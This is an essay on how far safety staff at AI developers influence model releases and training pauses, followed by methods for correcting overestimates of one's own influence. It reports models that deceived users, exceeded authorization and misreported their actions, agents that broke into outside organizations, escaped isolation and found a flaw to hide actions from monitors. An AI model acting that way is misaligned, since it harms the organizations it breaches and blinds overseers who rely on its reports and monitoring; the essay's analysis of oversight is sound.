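Safety staff can influence a release most directly by testing the model beforehand. Mint's *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios* describes how Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which looks for dangerous abilities, started a thousand copies of a model in October 2024 and told them to hack into simulated targets. Logan Graham, who ran the team, had to work out when a model was too dangerous to release.

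A test result matters more if the company has said in advance how it will respond. In its safety policy at the time, Anthropic promised to delay any model that came close to certain abilities, such as giving significant help with a biological weapon, until it had fixes in place. Someone who helps write such a threshold can affect a decision years later if the company keeps it.

Safety staff also advise executives and develop methods that engineers build into the product, which rarely requires anyone to give up a launch. Someone more senior usually makes the final decision about tests, thresholds and advice. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organization Apollo Research, told Mint that without hard constraints a company can easily persuade itself to cut its testing short to keep up with rivals.

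Something like this seems to have happened at OpenAI in May 2024. Employees told the Washington Post that testers had about a week to check GPT-4o, and that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but admitted the launch had been stressful for staff.

### The model OpenAI did not release

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to add to ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests found the model more deceptive than its predecessor and inclined to go beyond what users had authorized. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It scored worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, according to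 The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*.

A recent OpenAI case is strong evidence that safety staff can affect a release. Researchers flagged safety concerns while testing GPT-6.1 Astra, and the company then cancelled the scheduled launch, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*. Without those tests, executives might not have learned of the problem until customers reported it.

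But OpenAI had other reasons to hesitate. In July its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and another of its models had accessed an Australian health database. Altman had just backed calls for slower development. Launching a model known to exceed its instructions would have been embarrassing after these events. The model's safety problems also made it a worse product, because businesses don't want an assistant that does things they haven't approved and then misreports them.

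Jain's staff may have talked leaders out of a launch they wanted, or they may have given nervous leaders a good reason to cancel. The published accounts fit both explanations. To tell which happened, we would need to know whether OpenAI would have shelved the same model, with the same test results, before the break-in.

Even if the tests were decisive, an individual tester may have made little difference. Suppose five people test a model and each has a 50% chance of noticing a serious flaw, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them notices is

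*1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 97%*

Suppose five testers each have an independent 50% chance of noticing a flaw. The chance that at least one of them notices it is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. With four testers it would be 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%, so each tester adds only three percentage points. But each tester will notice the flaw half the time, which is 16 times as often as she will be the only one to notice it. If she assumes the company would have missed every flaw she finds, she will overestimate her counterfactual influence sixteenfold. The assumption would be correct if she were the only tester.

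### Pauses after the break-ins

In August, OpenAI paused part of the training of its newest models for two weeks. Anthropic suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks after discovering that its models had broken into three organizations during tests. OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet.

During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents found ways to reach the internet and communicate with one another when they should have been isolated. OpenAI fixed the flaws, restricted internet access and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after stopping, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

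The timing suggests that the incidents caused most of the change. In late May, when an OpenAI team noticed unauthorized communication by its models, nobody escalated it and training continued. Four months later, OpenAI stopped training over a single model's limited access to the internet. It presumably employed many of the same safety staff in both months, but a break-in had made news around the world in between.

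Staff may still have influenced how long the pauses lasted and what the company repaired, because alarmed executives still need people who know where the weaknesses are. But staff did not find every weakness. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, the two outside evaluators, had found several more in a trial review, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

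These pauses count as changes of course because they altered a decision about training, but they were short. An insider who hoped to stop that training altogether would have seen it stop for only 11 days before OpenAI resumed training the same class of models under tighter security.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

On 12 September Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that he wanted slower progress and closer checks because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors that some banking regulators place inside banks.

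A month later, six METR employees had hardware, office space and access to internal tools at Anthropic, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish their findings without the company's approval, apart from limited redactions.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also mentions the White House accord, in which AI developers pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Trump and the companies signed it on 29 September, so it can't explain a promise Anthropic had made more than two weeks earlier, though it may have made the promise harder to abandon. METR had also been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports for the past year. The safety staff who worked with METR probably made the larger arrangement easier to set up, even if the break-in prompted it.

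KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI copied the promise on the day Anthropic made it. So a safety researcher who helped make the arrangement work at Anthropic may also have had some influence on OpenAI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that when a candidate joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice once a few people have done this. If he is right, a researcher can put some pressure on a developer by refusing to work there. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that candidates may name a practice just to seem a good fit for Anthropic.

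### Anthropic's delayed training run

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The company wanted to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment first. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues, had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security projects, and was moving more than 100 others.

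Amodei said that no incident had caused the delay. If that is true, the delay is better evidence of influence from inside than OpenAI's pauses are, because Anthropic acted before anything had gone wrong with that model. But Amodei is the chief executive, and he says he has worked on AI risks since 2016. His staff may have persuaded him that security was not good enough, or he may have decided that himself and assigned them to fix it. Anthropic has not published anything that shows which happened.

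Outsiders also can't confirm how large the delay was. A reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether the company had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* similarly complains that only Anthropic ever saw the original date. Its author still believes there was some delay, because Anthropic told investors about one of "more than a month" in the prospectus for its share listing in October, and a false statement there could get the company into legal trouble.

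The setback was real but limited. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) notes that smaller experiments continued and will make up some of the lost time. Anthropic also held back some newer models from general release until it had better safeguards against misuse, but it had released two updated models on 9 November. An earlier delay seems to have set Anthropic back more. Amodei has said that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June, and that this probably used up much of a several-month lead.

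The six-week delay may not have made anyone much safer, whoever caused it. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement. On his view, a researcher who could prove that she caused the whole delay would have taken a small step in the right direction.

### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

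In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Co-founder Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led the team, and OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured so far.

In May 2024 both leaders left, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do. Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen people, that the team had never received anything close to its 20% and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests.

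An insider who joined the team in 2023 had good reason to expect influence. Her boss was a famous co-founder, and the company had publicly promised the team a fixed share of its computing power, its scarcest resource. The team published research, including work on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one, but it could not make the company provide the promised computing power.

The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered a share of what OpenAI had in 2023. Suppose a company's computing power doubles every year. A fifth of what it has today will be a tenth of the total after one year and

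*20% ÷ 2⁴ = 1.25%*

after four. An employee who remembers "a fifth of the computing power" would overestimate her team's standing even if the company kept its word.

### Safety staff who left

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI, told Fortune in August 2024 that about 30 people there had been working on the safety of highly capable future systems, and that only about 16 remained. He thought those who left had given up one by one. This was one critic's estimate, and it depends on whose work counts as safety.

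People leave for many reasons, so these departures don't reliably measure failed influence. In the discussion under *Ten people on the inside*, by Shlegeris, one participant who had talked to many people who left AI companies over concerns about caution said most had found the work unpleasant and thought they could do better research elsewhere. Another estimated that about six people had criticized OpenAI's attitude to risk as they left. A third thought only one or two had quit any leading developer to protest about safety policies.

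A former OpenAI employee in the same discussion said he left partly because he distrusted the company's leaders, which he distinguished from objecting to its safety policies. He added that many of the policies safety people push for, including some he had pushed for himself, mostly showed that a company was willing to make sacrifices and did little to reduce the danger. So an insider who gets a policy adopted should also ask what harm it prevents.

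When safety staff leave because they have no influence, those who remain are a poor sample of everyone who has done the work. A new recruit who asks them whether they feel listened to will mostly hear from people who do.

### The pause Anthropic no longer promises

In its September 2023 safety policy, Anthropic committed to pausing training if its models became too capable for its safeguards. This was about as strong a promise as safety-minded staff could have wanted, because in theory it would have stopped the company's main business without anyone having to persuade the company at the time.

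Anthropic soon changed parts of the policy. In 2023 it had also promised to define its fourth level of safeguards before training a model that needed the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that in May 2025 Anthropic released a model under the third level without meeting that promise in full. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was out of date and that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked. The newer policy specified which abilities would require the fourth level but left out the detailed warning signs Anthropic had promised.

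In February 2026 Anthropic removed the pledge to pause. It would now consider delaying only if it had a significant lead over competitors and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. The company argued that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would set the pace and the world might be more dangerous. It also said one company could not achieve some of the strongest safeguards by itself. In place of the pledge, it promised regular public reports on risk and a published plan for improving safety.

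Critics saw this as proof that a developer will drop a promise once keeping it might put it at a disadvantage. But the company's argument has some merit, because a pause by one developer does little if its rivals catch up within months. Not all safety-minded staff opposed the change. Holden Karnofsky, who had written about the dangers of AI for years before he joined Anthropic, helped shape the new policy and defended it in public. If he made a difference, he is an insider whose influence loosened a commitment. Whether that made the company safer depends on whether his argument is right.

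Nine months later Anthropic delayed its training run, although its policy no longer required it to. In this case the judgment of its leaders mattered more than the policy's text. This suggests that a researcher whom those leaders trust may have more influence than one who spent three years drafting the policy's thresholds.

Anyone who counts a written commitment as part of her influence should allow for its removal. Suppose there is a one in four chance each year that executives drop it. The chance that it is still in force when she needs it, three years later, is

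*0.75³ ≈ 42%*

This may be too generous, because executives are more likely to drop a commitment just as it begins to restrict them.

### Authority, metrics and personal risk

For *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021), Rakova and colleagues interviewed people at technology companies who work on "responsible AI", which mostly means preventing unfairness, privacy violations and similar harms. They found that companies usually reacted to problems after pressure from customers, the press or regulators. Often no team was clearly responsible for preventing them. Some people did the work on top of their official job and got little credit for it in performance reviews.

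*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali et al., 2023) identifies three main obstacles to ethics work inside companies. Product teams cared most about launching on time. Companies rewarded what they could measure, and ethical improvements were hard to measure. Companies also reorganized teams so often that ethics workers lost the contacts they needed to get things done. These workers had little authority, so they had to persuade colleagues one at a time and took a personal risk when they raised a problem. The risk was greatest for people from marginalized backgrounds.

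These studies relied on workers' own accounts, and most of the work they describe has little to do with catastrophic risk. Safety staff at a frontier developer may have more authority, as Jain seems to have had over GPT-6.1 Astra. But the lack of a metric may be an even bigger problem for them. A team that reduces bias can compare error rates before and after its work, while a team that prevents a catastrophe has no such evidence of its effect. Its members can therefore believe they have achieved a great deal while their managers believe they have achieved little.

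The firing of three OpenAI safety researchers in autumn 2026 illustrates the personal risk. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. In a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he says managers told him he was fired over how he communicated with METR, although "talking to METR was my job." He believes the real reason was his warnings about safety. OpenAI denies this and cites a serious breach of trust. On either account, he had influence only as long as his managers trusted him, and he seems not to have noticed that he was losing their trust.

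### How much can ten people get done?

Shlegeris thought the ten worried employees in his imagined company might get about 3% of its computing power.

Others who discussed his post thought this far too high. Ten people out of a thousand researchers are 1% of the staff, which is a natural starting point, but one critic lowered it to perhaps 0.3% because the company would value their work less than other research. Another suspected that 3% would be more than OpenAI had promised the Superalignment team. A defender of the higher figure replied that many of the ten people's requests would be easy to justify on other grounds, such as monitoring how staff use the company's models.

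The critic who suggested 0.3% still thought it was enough for useful work. His biggest objection was that almost every useful measure makes somebody's work harder, and he also doubted that ten randomly chosen safety researchers would achieve much. A defender of the idea agreed that at least some of the ten would need political skill unusual among safety researchers. The company might keep information from the ten, or decide that people who worry about misalignment cause trouble and stop hiring them. Information also spreads poorly in any fast-growing company with a thousand employees, even when nobody is hiding anything.

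The supporters of the idea did not think it applied everywhere. One supporter normally advised safety staff not to leave a company that had very few such staff, but made an exception for Anthropic because so many people there would try to put sensible measures in place that one more would add much less. Insiders may therefore make less difference at companies where more of their colleagues share their aims.

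All of this is informed guesswork about an imaginary company. It is useful mainly for showing that people who know these companies well and share the same worries differed tenfold over something as concrete as a computing budget.

### Adopted work and changes of course

Safety staff have a much better record of getting their methods adopted than of changing a company's direction. Reinforcement learning from human feedback was already "very common" by July 2023, according to Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity*. Developers now routinely test models for dangerous abilities, and outside evaluators work inside the companies. Most of these practices also helped the companies, or at least did not stop them from launching anything.

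A company can adopt a method without knowing how much danger it removes. While training on human feedback was spreading through the industry, Evan Hubinger at Anthropic was planning to build a deceptive version of Claude to find out whether such training would remove the deception. Neither he nor his colleague Jared Kaplan knew the answer, though Kaplan thought it might.

Many people accepted Korbak's idea of monitoring the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts, but by his account OpenAI was still building models that made the idea less useful. He and Mikita Balesni, who lost his job at the same time, led an influential paper on this kind of monitoring. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Mowshowitz quotes an outsider who credits the three with a central part in the Hugging Face investigation and in efforts to get developers to agree on a common monitoring standard. Korbak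 spent his last months at OpenAI warning that its newer models were becoming harder to monitor.

An insider estimating her influence on what her company trains and releases should therefore exclude most of the work of hers that it adopted, however valuable. That leaves only a handful of decisions in all of 2026, at two companies with thousands of employees, and most of those decisions were made after something had already gone wrong.

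Safety work that developers adopt also depends less on insiders. Shlegeris expects that many more people who worry about catastrophe will work outside a careless developer than inside it, and he wants them to design methods that its few safety staff could install with few resources. Those staff would still be essential, because somebody has to install the methods, but they would share the credit with people who never worked there.

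## How can an estimate of one's own influence be corrected?

An insider can overestimate her influence even if people in general judge theirs correctly. Most people who take a job to change a company believe they can change it, and some of them are mistaken.

### Why joiners overestimate

Suppose we knew how much each possible recruit would raise or lower the chance that a company changes some major decision. Suppose also that these effects averaged an increase of one percentage point, with a standard deviation of one point. About two-thirds of recruits would then raise the chance by zero to two points, and about one in six would lower it, perhaps by irritating executives.

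No recruit knows her own figure, so each makes an estimate, which is as likely to be too high as too low. The errors have a standard deviation of two points, which makes them twice as large as the real differences between people. (These numbers are invented, and both influence and errors follow a bell curve.)

A recruit who estimates her influence at six points may be unusually influential, or she may have made a large error. Since errors vary more than influence does, error probably explains most of the gap between her estimate and the average. To find the share that real influence explains, she divides the variance of influence by the variance of the estimates, which is the variance of influence plus that of the errors:

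*1² ÷ (1² + 2²) = 0.2*

She should therefore keep only a fifth of the gap:

*best guess = 1 + 0.2 × (6 − 1) = 2*

If only people who estimate more than four points take the job, about 9% of people will take it. Their estimates average about 5.0, so their real influence averages 1 + 0.2 × (5.0 − 1), or about 1.8. They expect almost three times as much influence as they will have, even though nobody in the example is vain. The people who stay away underestimate theirs, with an average estimate of 0.6 points when they would have had 0.9.

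The less people know about their influence, the more the joiners overestimate it.

| Standard deviation of errors | Best guess for someone who estimates 6 | Joiners' average estimate | Joiners' average influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 6.4 | 1.3 |

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same effect when one person chooses among several options. In its simulation, someone chose among three options using unbiased estimates with a standard deviation of 1. When the options were equally good, the chosen one fell short of its estimate by 0.85 on average. When each was one unit better than the next, the average shortfall was 0.54, even though the person picked the best option 73% of the time. (The paper originally gave this second shortfall as 0.22, which Smith and Winkler corrected in *Correction to "The Optimizer's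 Curse"* (2007).) So even when it is sensible to pick the option with the highest estimate, it can be a mistake to believe that estimate.

An insider goes through this kind of selection twice when she picks the most promising of several jobs and then takes it only if she expects to have enough influence.

*Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)* (Van den Steen, 2004) shows that rational people who start with different beliefs will tend to choose actions whose chances of success they overestimate. They will also overestimate their control over the outcome, credit their successes to their own choices and blame their failures on outside causes. The model produces these errors without assuming vanity, which psychologists often use to explain them.

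In a 1999 experiment, Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo tested whether overconfidence leads people to join competitions. Each player had $10 and decided whether to enter a market with room for only a few firms. If it had room for two, the top-ranked entrant earned $33, the next earned $17, and every other entrant lost the $10. In some rounds chance decided the ranking, and in others a quiz or puzzles did. More players entered when the ranking depended on skill. The difference was largest among people who had volunteered knowing that skill would matter, who seemed to overlook that the other players had volunteered for the same reason.

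The result may not generalize, because six of the eight sessions included only men. Danková and Servátka (2019), in *Gender Robustness of Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, repeated the experiment with 59 men and 59 women and could not reproduce the main finding. Volunteers who knew that skill would matter entered less often than others. In a further experiment with an addition task, knowing this made no difference.

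This weakens the evidence that people ignore how strong their competitors are. But the selection argument doesn't depend on that evidence, because the joiners in the example never compare themselves with anyone. The argument requires only that they make noisy estimates and act on them.

### What if she has already allowed for this?

An insider who has already lowered her estimate from six points to two has no further bias to remove. If she reads about the optimizer's curse and applies the formula a second time, she gets 1 + 0.2 × (2 − 1), or 1.2, which is too low.

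If everyone corrected their estimates before deciding, the same people could still join. They would need a corrected estimate above 1.6 instead of an uncorrected one above 4, and the average influence they expected would match the average they had, 1.8 points. But if the job is worth taking only for someone whose actual influence is at least four points, hardly anybody should take it, because an original estimate would have to be at least 16 to remain at four or more after correction.

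Most people don't seem to make the correction unprompted. *Good Choice, Bad Judgment*, by Tong, Feiler and Ivantsova, reports four studies in which students and managers behaved as if they did not know that they were more likely to have overrated an option if they had chosen it. Tuck School of Business' *Curb Your Enthusiasm* describes one of the experiments, in which people read the details of recently sold houses, picked the one they thought had fetched the highest price, and guessed that price. Their guesses were much too high compared with guesses about houses assigned at random. In a later experiment, people overestimated the price of the house they would pick even before they picked it, so they were not just defending an earlier choice.

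The error grew when the options were close in value, hard to judge or numerous. Someone comparing jobs at AI developers may well face all three conditions. Feiler's advice is to "pick the one that looks best, then curb your expectations for it."

Making the correction requires guessing the average influence of people like the recruit. If it were 0.1 points instead of 1, the recruit who estimated six should expect 0.1 + 0.2 × (6 − 0.1), or about 1.3. The assumption that influence follows a bell curve may also be wrong. If most employees have almost no influence and a few have a great deal, an estimate of six could be about right for someone the chief executive already phones for advice, since most people who estimate six lack such evidence.

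The correction can also change which job looks best. Suppose an applicant estimates her influence at four points in a post similar to one she has held before and six points in a newly invented post. Her errors have a standard deviation of 1 for the familiar post and 2 for the new one. Her corrected estimates are 2.5 for the familiar post and 2 for the new one, so she should prefer the familiar post, even though it looked worse at first.

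### Reference class forecasting

To guess the average, she needs to know what happened to other people. Planners of roads and railways use a formal method for this called reference class forecasting. A planner compares the results of similar finished projects with their forecasts, then adjusts her own forecast to match. For example, if half of comparable railways went at least 40% over budget, she adds 40% to her budget to have an even chance of staying within it.

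Flyvbjerg's *From Nobel Prize to project management* reports that the American Planning Association endorsed the method in April 2005 and urged planners never to rely solely on conventional forecasts. According to Homes England, the UK government's housing agency, Britain's transport department uses the method, and it is recommended practice in Switzerland, Denmark, the Netherlands and Australia. The UK government's *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020) updated the data set behind the British figures.

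The method has official approval, but that doesn't prove it makes forecasts more accurate. When Buehler's students based their forecasts on when they usually finished work, the forecasts were no longer too optimistic on average, but individual forecasts were no more accurate. Nobody seems to have tried the method on employees' estimates of their own influence.

An insider could try it on a small scale. Suppose she expects to change three major decisions in five years, and she asks around about the last 20 people who held similar posts for that long. Sixteen of them changed none, three changed one each, and one changed two. That is five decisions among 20 people, or 0.25 each. If she again keeps a fifth of the gap, she should expect

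*0.25 + 0.2 × (3 − 0.25) = 0.8*

That is still more than three times the average, so she should be able to say what she can do that most of the 20 could not.

Her list has to include people who left, and she has to ask which of the five decisions would have changed anyway. She may be tempted to compare herself only with people she hopes to resemble, such as the researcher whose test stopped a launch, so it would be safer to let a friend choose the list. If she can't get a list, the older cases from other organizations suggest that each large request she makes has a chance of success between well under 1% and 10%.

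### Arguing against the plan

An applicant usually learns about a job in stages, from interviews, conversations with staff and the company's published research. She may read each new piece of information as support for what she already wants to do.

In *When deciding creates overconfidence*, Boyle, Russo and Kim (2025) gave each entrepreneur an introduction to a possible business, either a laundry additive or a coating for wooden furniture, followed by four items about matters such as distribution and market size. The researchers had written and pretested each item to favour neither accepting nor rejecting the business. The entrepreneurs still tended to read the items as support for whichever choice they were leaning towards, which made them more confident and so more likely to misread the next item.

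Entrepreneurs who turned the business down became overconfident in the same way, so a researcher who refuses a job at an AI developer on principle may be as overconfident in her decision as one who accepts.

Trying to be objective probably won't help much. Boyle and colleagues report that people don't notice the distortion while it is happening, and that people who think they were biased distorted the information no more than those who think they were fair.

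Asking people to consider the opposite result reduces bias more than telling them to be fair. In an experiment published in 1984, Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies of whether it deters murder, one supporting each side. Participants told to be fair and unbiased still rated the study that agreed with them as better. Others had to ask themselves, at each step, whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had reached the opposite result, and this largely removed the bias. The researchers called the method "considering the opposite".

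If a company postpones a launch after an insider objects, she may conclude that executives listen to her. She should ask what she would have concluded if they had gone ahead. If she would have blamed unusual pressure on the executives that week, she is counting successes as evidence of her influence and ignoring failures.

The psychologist Gary Klein recommends a related exercise called a premortem, in which people imagine that their plan has failed and write down why. Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested it in 2010 on people reviewing a university's plan for a flu epidemic. The premortem lowered their confidence in the plan more than other ways of criticizing it did. That is useful for overconfident people, but the test did not show that the lower confidence was more accurate.

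Before taking the job, a candidate could run a premortem by imagining that five years have passed and the company has done nothing differently because of her, then writing down why. She might write that she spent all her time on tests nobody had asked to see, or that she heard about each launch after executives had fixed the date. If she writes the second explanation, she can ask at the interview who attends the meetings where the company sets launch dates and whether her post would include them. A premortem can therefore improve her plan as well as her estimate of her influence, whereas dividing that estimate by some number improves only the estimate.

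### Asking people outside the company

People often predict others' behaviour better than their own, so friends who know the insider but don't work with her may be able to correct her estimate. 80,000 Hours advises people to discuss any role at an AI developer with others who worry about the risks, and to keep spending time with such people after they join, so that their views don't drift just because of the people around them. This advice is reasonable, but 80,000 Hours offers no test of it.

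The closest evidence comes from the people who observed Buehler's students. These observers erred towards pessimism, so an insider shouldn't simply replace her own estimate with her friends'.

How she asks a friend for an estimate probably matters. If she says she expects to change three decisions and asks whether that sounds right, he will base his estimate on three. She would do better to describe the job and ask for his figure before giving hers. He also needs to hear about her past attempts to change an employer's mind, including the ones that failed.

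Asking several people helps if their errors are independent. In the recruits' example, the error in one estimate had a standard deviation of 2. Averaging four independent estimates of that quality would reduce it to 1, so a recruit could move halfway from the general average toward the four-person average, instead of a fifth of the way toward a single estimate. But friends who know the company only from her descriptions will share most of her mistakes, so averaging four of their estimates may be little better than using one.

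An insider can partly correct her estimate on her own by considering how someone else would do in her position. Boyle and colleagues cite a 1988 survey in which 85% of entrepreneurs gave their own business better than even odds of success, while 48% said the same about another business like theirs. An insider could ask what another researcher with her record would achieve in the same post, then explain why her estimate for herself is different.

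80,000 Hours also says that people who are unusually sensitive to incentives and social pressure probably shouldn't work at an AI developer. This advice is hard to follow because most people think they are less biased than others, so a friend is more likely to know whether it applies to them.

### Keeping a record

Once an insider has started work, she can compare her forecasts with what happens. Before each attempt to change a decision, she can write down what she is asking for, what would count as success and how likely she thinks success is. Afterwards, she can write down what the company did and whether it had other reasons to do it.

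She can learn little from a single result. Friedman (2025), in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, gives the example of a general who puts the chance of winning a battle at 70% and then loses. He may have judged badly or been unlucky. But we can check whether generals won about 70% of all the battles they gave a 70% chance of winning.

An insider can learn quite a lot from ten attempts if she started out much too optimistic. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that her objections succeed 30% of the time and that they succeed 5% of the time, and all ten fail. The chance of ten failures is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, if the higher rate is right, and 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, if the lower one is. The probability that her success rate is 30% has therefore fallen from a half to

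*0.028 ÷ (0.028 + 0.599) ≈ 4%*

The record is much less useful for telling small chances apart. If she thought her chance of success on each attempt was equally likely to be 5% or 1%, ten failures would lower the probability that it is 5% only from 50% to about 40%. Someone who hopes to change one or two enormous decisions in her career will never have a long enough record to judge her success rate from those decisions alone.

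An employee should write down what she expects to influence, and what would count as success, before she knows the result. Otherwise she can blame each failure on bad luck and count a footnote in the launch document as a success. *Skill or Luck?* (Van den Steen, 2002) shows how crediting success to skill and failure to luck hinders learning.

No experiment has tested whether keeping such a record improves employees' estimates of their influence. A record cannot show what the company would have done without her, though she can get a rough idea by also noting what happens to launches she does not object to.

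### Deciding in advance when to leave

A record doesn't help someone who explains away whatever it contains, so some people decide before joining an organization what would make them leave, as Carlsmith did before he went to Anthropic.

If an employee decides in advance what would make her leave, her conditions work best when somebody else could check them. "I will leave if the company becomes reckless" relies on her own judgment, which her job may change. A better condition is "I will leave if the company releases a model that fails one of the safety thresholds in force today", because other people could check whether that has happened. She should keep a copy of the thresholds, because the company may rewrite them, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause.

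This condition concerns the company's behaviour, but she also needs one about her own influence. She might write that she will leave by June 2029 unless she can name one decision she changed and a colleague who took part in that decision agrees that she changed it. Without a date, she could stay indefinitely, always expecting to have influence soon.

Nobody has tested whether writing down conditions for leaving makes employees leave at the right time. The nearest evidence concerns plans of the form "if X happens, I will do Y". Peter Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran pooled 94 tests of such plans in 2006 and found that the plans made people considerably more likely to reach their goals. But most of these people had goals like exercising more, which is much easier than giving up a career.

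An insider can make it easier to quit by giving a friend a copy of her conditions for leaving, which the friend can ask about on the agreed date. She can also save money; 80,000 Hours suggests enough to live on for six to twelve months. It also recommends that she keep asking herself whether she could switch jobs and whether her decisions are making that harder.

She may later learn that a condition was wrong, for example because a threshold was badly designed and releasing the model was safe. If she had promised never to change the conditions, she would then have to leave for no good reason. But the promise would be worthless if she could change them at will. As a compromise, she could allow herself to change a condition only before the company has broken it, and only after explaining the reason to the friend who holds the copy.

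### When the correction changes the answer

Suppose a safety researcher thinks her work lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.001 percentage points, and that she raises it by 0.0003 points by helping the company move faster. On balance, she lowers the risk by 0.0007 points. If she divides the benefit by five and leaves the harm alone, she gets

*0.001 ÷ 5 − 0.0003 = −0.0001*

so she is now making a catastrophe slightly more likely.

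She does net harm if she has overestimated the benefit by a factor of more than 3.3. The joiners in the earlier example overestimated theirs by a factor of about 2.8, so she would still do a little good if she were wrong by that much. Dividing the whole estimate by five would be right if the average recruit had no effect.

A defender of such jobs can reply that tiny chances are worth taking when the stakes are vast. The corrected benefit is 0.0002 percentage points, or two in a million. If a catastrophe would kill eight billion people, that is equivalent to saving 16,000 lives, far more than most careers save. This is a good reason to take a job that does no harm, but high stakes magnify harm too. By the same calculation, a researcher who raises the risk by 0.0001 percentage points does harm equivalent to causing 8,000 deaths.

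The defender's better argument is that the harm may be overestimated too. Someone who exaggerates her own importance will probably also exaggerate how much she speeds the company up, especially if the runner-up for the job would have sped it up just as much. If she divides both figures by five, the benefit is 0.0002 and the harm is 0.00006, so the job is still worth doing.

But selection makes errors in estimating a job's benefit and its harm less likely to cancel. People take these jobs when the benefit minus the harm looks large enough, so those who join tend to have overrated the benefit and underrated the harm, while those who refuse tend to have done the opposite. A joiner who assumes the two errors are equal is probably overestimating her net benefit, though she may still be right that the job does more good than harm.

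She should therefore estimate the harm separately, using its own reference class. The harm may be easier to estimate than the benefit, because a company can often tell how long projects took before and after someone joined, while nobody knows how many catastrophes her colleagues have prevented.

### Correcting too much

A researcher can also correct her estimate too much and turn down a good job. Suppose she has already consulted friends, looked at comparable cases and lowered her estimate of the benefit to 0.0006 points, which is correct. The harm is 0.0003 points. Then she reads that people like her overestimate their influence, so she lowers her estimate again, dividing it by five. The benefit now seems to be 0.00012 points, less than the harm, and she turns the job down.

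Warnings about overestimation will mostly reach people who joined the company because they worry about the danger and hope to reduce it. Someone who joined for the salary, or who thinks the danger is imaginary, has no such estimate to correct. If worried people all correct too far and leave, the company will fill their posts with people who don't worry.

The effect of turning down a job at a risky company depends on how many worried researchers do the same. If only one does, the company will probably hire another worried researcher, and little will change. If a hundred do, there may be no worried applicants left. Each of them could be right that her own refusal makes almost no difference, even though together they would change who works there.

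An insider can always claim that somebody worse would replace her, so the argument is easy to abuse. She can test it by asking who else applied for the job, or who took it when the last person left. If her predecessors shared her concerns, the next person probably will too.

Overestimating one's chances may also have some value. Boyle and colleagues mention the idea that overconfident entrepreneurs are "optimistic martyrs", whose failures teach everybody else what doesn't work. Reformers inside a company could teach later reformers in the same way if they record what they tried and why it failed. But a failed business mostly hurts its owner and investors, whereas an insider who speeds up a dangerous technology without making it safer endangers everyone.

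To avoid correcting twice for the same bias, an insider can write down her first estimate, the corrected one and the reason for the change. When she next comes across a warning about overconfidence, she can check whether she has already allowed for it.
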